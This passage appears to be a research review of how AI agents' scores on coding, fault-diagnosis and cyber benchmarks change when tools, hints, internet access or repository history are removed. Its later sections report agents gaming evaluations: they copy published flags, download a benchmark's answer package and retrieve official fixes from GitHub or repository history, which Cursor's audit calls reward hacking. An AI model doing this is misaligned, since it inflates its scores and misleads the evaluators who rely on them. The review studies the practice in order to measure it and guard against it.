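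The way Mistral used the full tool set may explain both the loss and the apparent gain. On SWE-bench, it sent only 40.4% of its actions through bash and made about 31 calls per task to the dedicated tools. On Terminal-Bench, it sent 71.9% through bash and made about 13 calls per task to the dedicated tools. Removing those tools therefore disrupted most of its usual way of working on SWE-bench and much less of it on Terminal-Bench. Fan and colleagues favour this explanation.

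The planning experiment suggests that Mistral's loss is specific to working on a repository through the shell, rather than a sign of general weakness. Without its planning tool, Mistral scored 69.0% on SWE-bench, slightly more than with it, and the 550B model's score also stayed about the same.

Skill with the remaining tool thus explains these results better than general strength does. But this explanation is circular if the only evidence that a model is weak with bash is that it did badly when confined to bash. Fan and colleagues did not measure shell skill separately, and the comparison of Mistral's share of shell actions covers one model on two benchmarks and was made after the results were known. A proper test would first measure how well each model finds and changes files through the shell, then check whether those scores predict how much it loses on other tasks when confined to bash.

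The skill that matters is doing a particular kind of work with the remaining tool. "Good with bash" is also too broad a description, because Mistral did at least as well on Terminal-Bench with bash alone. Small errors can be enough to make an agent fail. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, for example, quoting errors kept a bash-only agent from reading how a database was organised, so it stored null values that the grader rejected. With a dedicated database tool, the same model read the existing records and inserted the new ones correctly.

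The level pass rates that Yang and colleagues found for Claude Code and Codex could reflect either the strength of the models or the agents' skill with a terminal. Both agents used recent, capable models, and both were designed to work in a terminal.

### An earlier test with more model families

A year earlier, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *LITA*. Their agent, Lita, has a file editor, a terminal, a search tool and tools for recording thoughts and plans. A second version, Lita-mini, has only the terminal. They ran both on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and allowed up to 50 turns per exercise.

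| Model | SWE-bench, Lita | SWE-bench, Lita-mini | Retained share | Polyglot, Lita | Polyglot, Lita-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 45.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.4% | 11.8% | 45% | 67.8% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.6% | 19.6% | 55% | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | – | 96.0% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.0% | 48.6% | 92% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0% | 57.8% | 93% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
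| Claude Opus 4 | 62.6% | 55.2% | 88% | 94.0% | 96.4% |

Dai and colleagues propose an "Agent Complexity Law", under which the gap between simple and elaborate agents shrinks as models improve and eventually becomes negligible. They measure the gap relative to the elaborate agent's score, so it equals the retained share minus one. On SWE-bench, the gap goes from −55% for GPT-4.1-mini to −7% for Claude Sonnet 4, the direction the law predicts.

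The results in the table also differ by company. On SWE-bench, the two OpenAI models lost about half their successes and the three Claude models lost about a tenth. The Claude models were also stronger, so this comparison cannot separate strength from model family. Polyglot comes closer to doing so, because GPT-5 with all its tools scored as well as the Claude models. Without those tools, GPT-5 lost 6.5 points, about the same as GPT-4o, which had scored less than half as high. All three Claude models gained about 2 points. This suggests that strength does not explain the difference.

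This supports the reading of Mistral's result, with some reservations. The Claude gains are small, and the scores are close to the maximum. Some figures that Dai and colleagues give for Lita in their main results appear under other names, including Lita-mini, in their comparison of versions, so differences of 2 points deserve little weight. The steady loss of about 7 points across four OpenAI models is more convincing.

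The loss for GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model, also depended heavily on how many attempts it got. Dai and colleagues recorded whether an agent had succeeded by its second run of the tests. By that measure, GPT-5 fell from 85.1% with all its tools to 34.2% with only a terminal, keeping 40% of its success rate. By the end of 50 turns it kept 93%, so an experiment with a tight limit would have shown a much larger loss.

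The SWE-bench losses may also be partly due to the instructions. The same table includes scores for mini-SWE-agent, which also has only a shell but gives the model more guidance on using it. GPT-4.1 scored 39.6% with that agent, twice its 19.6% with Lita-mini and more than its 35.6% with all of Lita's tools. Dai and colleagues object that mini-SWE-agent's handcrafted rules partly encode how to solve the tasks. Even if they do, telling GPT-4.1 how to work without Lita's tools could restore much of what it lost when they were removed.

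### Diagnosing faults with code or with ready-made tools

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, offer a sharper test, because all their models come from one family and the tasks can be done in two ways. Their agents investigate faults in online services built from many small programs that call one another. When one program runs out of memory, others that depend on it slow down too, so the most severe alarm may come from a program that isn't faulty. The agent has to name the faulty program and the type of fault from measurements such as processor load and delay. The test contained 375 cases from three systems, split equally among five types of fault.

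In one condition, the agent could only write and run Python on the measurements. In the others it had no Python and used some combination of three groups of dedicated tools:

- Six fetching tools return measurements, or simple summaries of them such as averages, and show which services are connected.
- Twelve analysis tools detect anomalies, sudden changes and relationships between measurements.
- Six diagnostic tools return a ranked list of suspects or an explanation of the fault.

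The next table gives the share of cases in which each model named the right service or the right type of fault.

| Model | Service, Python only | Service, all dedicated tools | Type, Python only | Type, fetching tools | Type, fetching and analysis tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8% | 45.7% | 17.5% | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.6% | 54.0% | 24.4% | 23.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.6% | 69.2% | 23.5% | 24.3% | 39.3% |
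| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.4% | 78.0% | 41.4% | 24.3% | 47.3% |

The strongest model, Qwen3.7-Plus, found the faulty service more often with plain Python than with all 24 dedicated tools. The other three models did much worse with Python. This comparison fits the idea that strong models need fewer special tools.

The two models in the middle don't follow the order. With dedicated tools, Qwen3-235B found the service far more often than Qwen3-32B, but with Python it did slightly worse. Replacing the tools with Python therefore lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 34 points and Qwen3-32B's by 14. Mistral shows the same pattern, but here it occurs within one model family. This suggests that writing one's own analysis is a separate skill from using someone else's, and that a model can get better at using analyses without improving as much at writing them.

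The ready-made diagnostic tools still saved time. With only those tools, Qwen3.7-Plus found the right service in 82.8% of cases, close to its score with Python, and took 36 seconds per case instead of 89.

The analysis tools had a different effect on naming the type of fault. With only fetching tools, all four models scored between 23% and 25%, a little above the 20% expected from guessing. Adding the analysis tools raised their scores by 4.3, 4.9, 15.0 and 23.0 points, from the weakest model to the strongest. Since the models started almost level, the difference in gains comes from how well they used the tools' results. An anomaly detector may report that processor load and delay are both unusual, but the agent still has to work out which is the cause.

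The order was different for finding the faulty service, where the same analysis tools helped the weakest model most, by 30.3 points, and the strongest by 11.3. A list of unusual measurements is a strong hint about where to look, and even a weak model can follow it, but identifying the type of fault from the list takes more reasoning.

A weak model can do worse when it has more tools than it can manage. Qwen3-8B called the diagnostic tools in only 0.8% of runs, yet its success at finding the service fell from 59.6% to 45.7% when they were available. It also took more steps and made more malformed calls, so removing the tools would have helped it. The larger models called the diagnostic tools in 61% to 94% of runs and did better with them, but they still made mistakes in using them. Qwen3-235B often narrowed the period that a tool examined, which made the tool's top suspect less accurate, and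 Qwen3-32B rejected nearly a third of the correct suspects it received.

### Web agents and who made the tools

Earlier studies of web agents disagreed about whether weaker or stronger models gain more from tools. *The Tool Illusion* suggests this depends on where the tools come from. It tested five models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. The agents could always click and type, so removing the extra tools was an interface restriction.

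One tool set consisted of more than 2,000 functions that human developers had written for the websites. It raised the success rates of all five models by 12 to 20 percentage points. The size of the gain was not clearly related to model strength, but stronger models tended to keep a larger share of their success rate when the functions were removed. GPT-5 fell from 49.9% to 36.5%, keeping 73% of its success rate, while GPT-5-nano, the weakest model, fell from 22.5% to 10.1% and kept 45%. Even the strongest model lost a good deal, because clicking through a page is slower and less reliable than sending the website a direct request.

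The benefit of tools written by a language model depended more on which model used them. One set, written by GPT-5-mini, raised GPT-5-nano's score from 24.4% to 28.6% and left GPT-5-mini's own score about the same. GPT-5 scored 52.9% without the tools and 50.9% with them. When the researchers varied which model wrote the tools, GPT-5-nano gained every time, while GPT-5 gained only from its own tools, and only by about a point. They think such tools pass on the abilities of the model that wrote them. A model that is already more capable than the writer gains little from the tools and may do better without them.

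In a further test, the researchers rewrote a set of tools as plain-language instructions that the agent could follow, adapt or ignore. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the tools or with neither. GPT-5-nano did not benefit in the same way, perhaps because it found running a finished tool easier than judging when to follow the instructions.

### When strength replaces a tool and when it makes use of one

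A stronger model depends less on a tool when it can do the tool's job with the tools that remain. The 550B Nemotron model could search and edit files through the shell, and Qwen3.7-Plus could write its own fault analysis in Python. Each workaround also required a particular skill, which is why Mistral and Qwen3-235B lost so much despite their high scores with all their tools.

Stronger models benefit more from a tool when they still have to interpret its output. The clearest case is the analysis tools in the fault-diagnosis experiment, which helped the strongest model name the type of fault about five times as much as they helped the weakest. A stronger model may therefore lose more when these tools are removed.

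How much a model loses depends on what else it can use. With fetching and analysis tools, Qwen3.7-Plus named the right type of fault in 47.3% of cases. With Python in their place, it scored 41.4%, because it could rebuild much of the analysis. With only the fetching tools, which can compute simple figures such as averages but cannot run an analysis the agent designs, it scored 24.3%. Qwen3-235B fell from 39.3% to about 24% both with Python and with only the fetching tools, because it could not write the analysis itself.

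Similar losses can therefore have opposite causes. Qwen3.7-Plus lost only 5.9 points when Python replaced the fetching and analysis tools, because it could do most of their work itself. Qwen3-8B lost only 4.3 points when it lost the analysis tools but kept the fetching tools, because the analysis tools had never helped it much.

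## Removing tools and information on cyber benchmarks

In a capture-the-flag task, an agent receives a short description, along with some files or the address of a practice server, and has to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Finding it requires solving a security problem, such as breaking a weak cipher or exploiting a faulty program, so submitting the right text shows that the agent solved the problem.

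As in coding, researchers have removed tools from agents on cyber benchmarks, and they have also withheld information about the problem. Agents usually worked around a missing tool but had much more trouble making up for missing information.

### Two models without Python or bash

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) describes tests that a network of government AI institutes ran together. The UK's AI Security Institute led the cyber part, with the EU AI Office and Australia. The institutes wanted to learn how test settings affect results rather than to rank models, so they identify the two openly released models they tested only as E and F.

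The models attempted 79 tasks from Intercode and 40 from Cybench. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that Intercode's tasks come from picoCTF, a contest for high school students. Cybench's tasks are much harder and come from four other competitions. Each model attempted each task ten times under each condition, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

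The agents normally had a Python tool, two bash tools, a text editor and a tool for giving up. The testers removed either the Python tool or both bash tools. Python and bash both stayed installed on the machine, so this restricted only the agents' interface. The prompts still named the missing tool, which the testers intended as an adverse condition.

Success rates fell whichever tool was missing. Seah and colleagues describe the decline as slight and show it in a chart without stating the numbers. Model E's success rate fell most without bash, while Model F did about as well without bash as without Python.

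Both models found simple workarounds. Without the bash tools, they ran shell commands through Python's standard libraries. They also used the text editor more, Model F nearly twice as often as before and Model E seven times as often. Without the Python tool, they started Python from the shell. Both sometimes kept calling the removed tool, probably because the prompt still mentioned it.

Working around missing tools took many more tokens. On Intercode, removing the Python tool raised Model E's token use by 604 million and Model F's by 372 million, which Seah and colleagues report as 13-fold and 120-fold increases. Averaged over 790 attempts, that is about 765,000 extra tokens per attempt for Model E and 471,000 for Model F.

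These multiples don't fit the other figures in the report. A 120-fold increase of 372 million implies that Model F originally used about 3 million tokens in total, or 4,000 per attempt. Yet about 4% of its Intercode attempts reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens, and two such attempts alone would use 5 million. The starting figure may cover only some of the tokens, or it may be wrong. Either way, the evidence that token use rose is stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

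The high token limit probably kept the fall in success small. With all its tools, Model F solved more than half of Intercode within 125,000 tokens per attempt, and neither model gained much beyond a million. An agent that needs several hundred thousand extra tokens to work around a missing tool has room for them under a limit of 2.5 million. Under a limit of 200,000, it might have failed many of the tasks it solved here.

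### Lower scores, but no significant effect

Seah and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all their runs, including those in which they varied the prompt, the token limit and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The statistical model is hierarchical, meaning that it groups tasks within benchmarks and estimates how much each setting matters once it has allowed for differences in difficulty. In outline:

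Success, on a transformed scale = benchmark and task + AI model + tools + prompt + token limit + temperature + (AI model × temperature)

Removing either tool had no statistically significant effect in the model. The lower raw scores are consistent with this, since a small fall can be real and still be within the range expected from chance.

The formula can also hide a loss that affects one model more than the other, because it allows the effect of temperature, but not of missing tools, to differ between Models E and F. If losing bash lowered Model E's score by 10 points and Model F's by none, the formula would estimate a shared loss of about 5 points, with a wide margin of error because the effect differs between the models. The raw scores appear to show a difference of this kind, so a fairer test would estimate the effect of each missing tool separately for each model.

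Ten attempts at each task were enough to reveal a substantial loss on Intercode. Model E solved 49% of the tasks on some attempts but not all, and Model F did so on 57%. If the success rates on those tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a direct comparison of a model with and without a tool would probably detect a drop of about 4 points. The drop would have to be larger to be detected if the missing tool mattered much more on some tasks than on others.

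Cybench provides much less evidence about the effect of removing tools. In runs with all the tools and a slightly higher temperature, Model E succeeded in 10.5% of attempts and Model F in 8.2%. These scores were so low that they had little room to fall, which is the floor effect described earlier.

Seah and colleagues nonetheless conclude that access to a broader set of tools "appears to improve" performance and lets a model reach its highest capabilities. Their experiment only weakly supports this, because they removed one of two tools that could do much the same work and never gave the agents more tools than usual. The outdated prompts may also have added to the loss, and a third condition with corrected prompts would have shown by how much.

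The results do support the narrower claim that having both bash and Python saved the agents a lot of effort, and that Model E in particular worked better when it could use bash directly.

### The higher-scoring model adapted worse

Model E scored higher than Model F on both benchmarks when it had all its tools. On Intercode, Model E scored 67.5% and Model F 56.5% in the higher-temperature runs. But Model E had more difficulty adapting to the loss of bash.

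Transcripts of the ordinary runs suggest a reason. Model E made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its attempts, compared with 12.4% for Model F. Its written reasoning barely changed from one step to the next in 55.3% of attempts, compared with 3.6% for Model F. An agent that tends to repeat a failed action is likely to be slow to try another tool. This explanation is a guess, because the testers did not report the same measures for the runs with missing tools.

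Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed attempts, while Model E abandoned fewer than 10%. Giving up early saves tokens, so Model F's lower token use doesn't necessarily mean it handled the restriction more skilfully.

As with Mistral in the coding experiments, a high unrestricted score was a poor predictor of how well the model adapted to restrictions, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

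The exercise also included an unplanned access restriction. One Intercode task required a file from the internet, but the agents' machine could not find the website's address. Both models failed all ten attempts, although a tester could open the file in an ordinary browser. Having both bash and Python was of little use without the file. An automated scan found internet failures in nearly all of the roughly 40 harder Intercode tasks and in very few of the easier ones. This does not prove that the missing connection made those tasks hard, and Seah and colleagues think that more capable models could have solved most of them in other ways.

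Seah and colleagues suggest uninstalling Python in future tests or stopping it from running shell commands. That would show what the agents can do when their usual workaround is also gone.

### An older agent without its special equipment

In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed more than a duplicate tool from their agent, CTFAgent, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo and had two additions designed for these tasks.

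One was an interactive environment that let the agent exchange messages with a server line by line, gave it hints about using its tools, and included a better decompiler, a program that turns compiled software back into readable code. Without it, the agent had a basic command line that showed a server's replies only after the exchange had ended. The other was a searchable collection of technical notes taken from published solutions to past challenges.

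The researchers tested each version once on 100 Intercode tasks and on 200 harder tasks, known as NYU CTF, from a competition at New York University.

| Version of CTFAgent | Intercode tasks solved | Retained share | NYU CTF tasks solved | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 73 | – | 18 | – |
| Without the interactive environment | 61 | 84% | 8 | 44% |
| Without the technical notes | 59 | 81% | 13 | 72% |

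It is unclear whether the drop from 73% to 61% is due to chance, because Ji and colleagues do not report how many tasks each version solved that the other did not. If the split was 16 to 4, as in the earlier example, p is about 0.01, but if it was 24 to 12, p is about 0.07. The loss on NYU CTF is significant if both versions solved at least three of the same tasks, which is likely, since the reduced version solved only eight.

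When the agent lost the interactive environment on Intercode, nearly all the decline in its performance arose before it had a workable plan, perhaps because it could no longer read the programs as easily. Ji and colleagues recorded whether the agent found the right approach, even if it never obtained the flag. The complete agent did so on 82 tasks and solved 89% of them. Without the interactive environment, it found the right approach on only 69 tasks but still solved 88% of them. These results appear to contradict the paper's conclusion that the environment mainly helped the agent exploit flaws it had already identified.

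Removing the technical notes shows more of the pattern that Ji and colleagues describe. Without the notes, the agent could often recognise the problem but was less able to solve it. It found the right approach on 76 tasks but solved only 78% of those.

These results come from a model that is now several generations old. A stronger model could replace part of the missing environment by writing a short program to exchange messages with a server. Models E and F succeeded in 57% to 68% of Intercode attempts with little more than bash and Python, although they were tested on fewer tasks and had a much larger token budget than CTFAgent.

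### Special tools and general ones

Other evidence suggests that newer agents can do much of this work with general tools. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a benchmark of flaws in real software, using two harnesses for ordinary coding and two for capture-the-flag tasks. All four harnesses achieved similar success rates, at an average cost of about $2 per task.

The four harnesses solved different sets of tasks. Together they solved 18.4% of the benchmark, nearly double what the best one solved alone. Specialised tools may have helped on some tasks and got in the way on others. But four runs of the same harness would also have solved different sets of tasks, so some of the gain comes from making four attempts.

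In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave six newer agents a computer stocked with common security tools. On website tasks, most worked mainly with Python and a general program for sending web requests. Only GPT-5.5, running in Codex, visibly used a specialised tool to look for hidden pages, and it also had the highest score. In one simulated company network, it failed to break into a server with a standard security toolkit, then succeeded in another attempt by writing its own program.

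The agents preferred general tools, which suggests that they would lose little without the special ones, but Liu and colleagues did not test this by removing those tools. An agent may depend on a tool it rarely uses, and GPT-5.5's search tool may have contributed to its lead.

### Solutions the agent remembers or looks up

An agent can also solve a published challenge because it already knows the answer. Organisers and players often post solutions online after a competition, so a model's training data may include them. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tried to restrict this knowledge by running an agent called D-CIPHER on 180 NYU CTF tasks with an added instruction that began "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment."

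With three attempts per task, the instruction lowered the success rate of GPT-4.1 from 14.4% to 9.4% and of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.8% to 10.0%. Their combined success rate fell from 13.6% (49 of 360) to 9.7% (35 of 360), so they kept 71% of their original rate.

Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that a good part of the original score came from remembered solutions. That might be true, but the instruction was a form of soft enforcement. Nothing prevented a model from using what it remembered, so memory could have contributed more than the drop indicates. The wording could also have lowered the score, because a model might read "any pre-trained knowledge" as a ban on ordinary security knowledge, which the researchers meant to allow. Treating the two totals as unrelated samples gives a p-value of about 0.10. A paired test might give a clearer result, but Lee and colleagues do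 not report one.

With web search, the same agent's success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, averaged over three models. The logs contained more direct evidence of answer retrieval. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 cases and followed a published solution in 8. In one case, it downloaded the benchmark's own software package, which contained the answers.

The rates correspond to 68 and 130 successes out of 540, so web search added 62 successes, almost exactly the number of copied flags. Copying may not explain the entire gain, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks anyway. Still, the score halving without web search would not show that the agent had lost half its skill.

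Lee and colleagues also entered agents in live competitions, where no solutions were available yet. The success rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF. The gap is consistent with the agents remembering old solutions, but the new challenges may also have been harder.

### Withholding the description of a flaw

Some information helps an agent without giving away the answer. For example, a public database may briefly describe a software flaw before every user has installed the fix. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* tested how much that description helps agents exploit the flaw.

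The 2024 study tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had their public descriptions and one (7%) when it didn't.

The agent kept its tools in both conditions, so only its access to information was restricted. It went from exploiting 13 of the 15 flaws to exploiting 1, retaining 8% of its success rate, far less than any agent in the coding or cyber experiments retained after losing a tool. Fifteen flaws are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance. The agent could exploit a flaw once it knew what to look for, but could rarely find one on its own.

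Wang and colleagues built CyberGym to vary such information in steps. It contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one. The four levels differ only in what the agent receives:

| Level | Information |
|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty program's code |
| 1 | The code and a written description of the flaw |
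| 2 | All of the above, and a record of where the program crashed |
| 3 | All of the above, and the published repair with the repaired code |

GPT-4.1 attempted each level in OpenHands, an open-source coding harness. At level 1, the agent succeeded on 141 flaws, or 9.4%. Without the description, its success rate fell to 3.5%, which is 37% of the level 1 rate. The crash record and the published repair each raised its success rate well above the level 1 rate.

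The size of the loss depends on which level counts as normal. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) treats level 1 as the most realistic, because a developer often has the code and a bug report but must work out how to trigger the bug. On this view, the higher levels give away part of the solution. Wang and colleagues regard level 3 as realistic too, because attackers study published patches to find vulnerabilities in systems that haven't installed them yet.

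Level 0 also changes the task, because an agent without a description does not know which flaw it is meant to find. If it finds a different one that the repair did not remove, it gets no credit. Part of the drop from 9.4% to 3.5% may therefore come from agents finding the wrong flaw rather than no flaw.

The agent's successes at level 0 don't seem to come from memorized training data. Without a description, it reproduced 5 (again 3.5%) of the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended. With a description it reproduced 8, but a difference of three is too small to show how much the description helped on this group.

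Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the current code of 431 projects, without any description of a flaw (level 0), and asked them to find flaws that nobody had reported. Any genuine new flaw counted. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. GPT-5, the stronger model, was therefore better at finding flaws unaided. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5 would lose a smaller share of its success without a description, because neither model was given one in this test.

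### Newer models with and without hints

A more recent benchmark by Liu and colleagues has 110 flaws in 15 web applications, and 8 simulated company networks with 156 computers in total. At the lowest level of information, the agent receives only a starting address. At further levels, it also learns which web pages are faulty or how the network is laid out, and then what kind of flaw each page has or which weaknesses the network contains.

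GPT-5.5 had the best results at the lowest level, averaging 16.1% on the web tasks and 31.7% on the networks. With more concrete hints, it reached 33.0% and 46.3%. Without those hints, it therefore kept 49% of its success rate on the web tasks and 68% on the networks.

These shares are higher than GPT-4's 8% in 2024 and GPT-4.1's 37% on CyberGym. However, the three experiments used different tasks and withheld different things, and GPT-5.5 scored lower with hints on the web tasks than GPT-4 did on its 15 flaws. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that newer models depend less on being told about a flaw. Testing that would require giving older and newer models the same tasks at the same levels of information.

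In the web tests, as in the 2024 study, finding the flaw was a large part of the difficulty. Agents often stayed on obvious pages and never reached the faulty ones. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two steps from the starting page but only 11% of those six steps away. For one of the six agents, providing just a list of the faulty pages raised the success rate by 21.8 percentage points.

More attempts seem to make up for some of the missing hints. Without hints, GPT-5.5 solved 28.2% of the web tasks in at least one of three attempts, close to the 33.0% it averaged per attempt with hints. On the networks, the corresponding figures were 43.9% and 46.3%. The comparison is uneven, because three attempts cost about three times as much as one and would have raised the score with hints as well.

 

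Wei and colleagues found a similar benefit from persistence with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Its success rate on Intercode, NYU CTF and Cybench rose when they allowed more attempts per task or more steps per attempt, although each addition helped less than the one before. They point out that cyber tasks suit this approach because an agent can usually tell at once whether it has succeeded. The approach works best on a file or program that the agent can copy and restart. A live system may lock an account or block a connection after several failures, and then the agent cannot make up for missing information by trying again.

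## Rerunning coding benchmarks without internet or repository history

An agent with an internet connection can look up the answers to coding benchmarks built from real bugs, just as it can with old capture-the-flag challenges. If its score falls when testers cut the connection, the cause may be lost access to answers, useful documentation or software it needed to install.

### How a connected agent finds the repair

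SWE-bench and its successors use issues that a project's developers have already fixed. The fix stays on GitHub, usually in a pull request, a page that shows a proposed change line by line. The issue text often contains a number or function name that an agent with internet access can use to find this page in one search.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) records Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, looking up a fix online. One task involved a Go function that could read an unlimited amount of input. After reading the bug report, the agent used its next four tool calls to fetch web pages, and the fourth retrieved the official fix.

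In another task, the researchers deliberately left the project's full version history in the repository. The bug report mentioned an earlier issue, number 56. The agent searched the history for that number, found a commit with the same change as the official fix, and followed it almost line for line. Le and colleagues do not regard this as malicious, because a human developer would investigate a recurring bug the same way.

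An agent without web tools can still use these routes if its shell can download pages. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, left the internet on during its SWE-bench Verified runs so that agents could install the packages they needed. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that some agents used package managers to install newer code, which can already include the fix.

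### Cursor's audit and sealed reruns

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 study by Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent. Cursor measured how often a model looked up repairs and what happened when it no longer could. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the test's designers did not intend.

Cursor used a model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer than those in SWE-bench Verified. The auditing model was given each problem and the agent's full transcript, but not whether the agent had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it extracted the fix from the repository's history.

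Agents sometimes inferred that a bug had already been fixed. In a task from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq. The bug did not appear because the copy of jq on its machine was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

Cursor then reran the benchmarks in a sealed harness. Before each run, the harness replaced the repository's history with a single commit. It also blocked internet access except to an approved list of package registries, the sites developers install software from.

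| Benchmark and model | Standard | Sealed | Drop, points | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | 84% |
| Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | 72% |
| Pro, Opus 4.6 | – | – | under 1 | – |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 | 90% |
| Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 | 90% |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.7 Max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 | 95% |
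| Multilingual, GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 | 95% |
| Multilingual, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 | 96% |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 | over 99% |

The two benchmarks are easy to confuse in Cursor's post. The 63% retrieval figure and the fall from 87.1% to 73.0% are for SWE-bench Pro. A longer table of 18 model settings has no benchmark in its heading, but its figures match the gaps Jain gives for Multilingual.

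Newer Claude models lost more than older ones, the opposite of what Fan and colleagues found when they took file tools away from the Nemotron models. On Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max led Opus 4.6 Max by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the sealed one, so part of the apparent progress between model generations came from getting better at finding existing answers. Composer 2.5 went from 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 Max in the standard harness to 4.5 points behind it in the sealed one.

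Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro. Jain acknowledges this and says Cursor does not treat Composer's standard score on that benchmark as reliable. Cursor has little reason to invent a result that makes its own product look worse, but it does have an interest in the wider argument, which favours benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench.

The size of the gaps depends on the set-up. Cursor used older task images that still contained later repository history, a leak that SWE-bench's maintainers have since closed. Agents also tried to find answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Drops of 14 and 21 points on 731 tasks are unlikely to be due to chance. Multilingual has only 300 tasks, so a gap of 1 to 4 points for any one model could be chance, although all 18 settings scored lower when sealed.

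### Estimating how much Opus 4.8 recovered

Cursor's retrieval rate allows an estimate of the recovered share, which is the part of the expected loss that an agent avoids by other means. This estimate is calculated from Cursor's published figures, and Cursor does not report it.

Suppose that Opus 4.8 had failed every task for which it had retrieved the repair, and that nothing else had changed. Its score would have been:

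87.1% × (1 − 0.63) ≈ 32.2%

Its sealed score was 73.0%, so:

Recovered share = (73.0 − 32.2) ÷ (87.1 − 32.2) = 40.8 ÷ 54.9 ≈ 74%

Opus 4.8 solved about 637 of 731 tasks in the standard harness and had retrieved the repair for about 401 of those. In the sealed harness it solved about 534. If that includes the 236 tasks it had solved without retrieval, it also solved about 298 of the 401 for which it had retrieved the repair. On this estimate, it could have solved most of the 401 tasks without looking up the repair.

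The estimate depends on the auditor labelling the runs correctly, and Cursor gives no error rate for it. The recovered share would fall to 68% if the true retrieval rate among successes was 50%, and rise to 77% if it was 70%. Transcripts can be hard to judge. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked nine model judges whether agents had cheated while rebuilding well-known programs. For the three stronger models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. Near-verbatim copying of a repair may be easier to recognise, but the 63% retrieval rate is still a model's judgement.

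The calculation also assumes that Opus 4.8 would repeat its other results exactly. But in Liu and Han (2026), *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a repeat run of one DeepSeek model changed the outcome of 6% to 8% of tasks. If Opus 4.8 lost 5% of its 236 unaided successes by chance, it must have recovered about 310 of the other 401 tasks, or 77%, to reach the same total. New successes on tasks it had failed before would lower the estimate.

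A more serious problem is that an agent could recover without reasoning its way to the repair. The approved package registries could still provide newer versions of some libraries, and the model could remember a repair from its training data. *Coding or Cheating? (2026)* describes a model working on the video program ffmpeg that appeared to remember the official code. It tried to download the patch, then searched the repository for later commits. When both attempts failed, it derived a fix by analysis, though its memory may have helped with that too. So the 74% measures how often Opus 4.8 succeeded without its earlier lookup, and it could overstate how often the model solved the problem from scratch.

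The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, because the sealed harness blocked ordinary documentation along with the answers. If some of the 14.1-point drop came from missing documentation, Opus 4.8 replaced more of the lost answers than the estimate suggests.

### Following the same tasks with GitHub blocked

While revising SWE-bench Pro, Dan, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026) found that an unnamed frontier model had copied the official solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%).

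This figure is close to the 74% estimated from Cursor's figures, and it doesn't require a guess about the other tasks. It may slightly understate the model's ability, because run-to-run variation could explain some of the 114 lost successes. As with Cursor's reruns, the model could have memorized some repairs.

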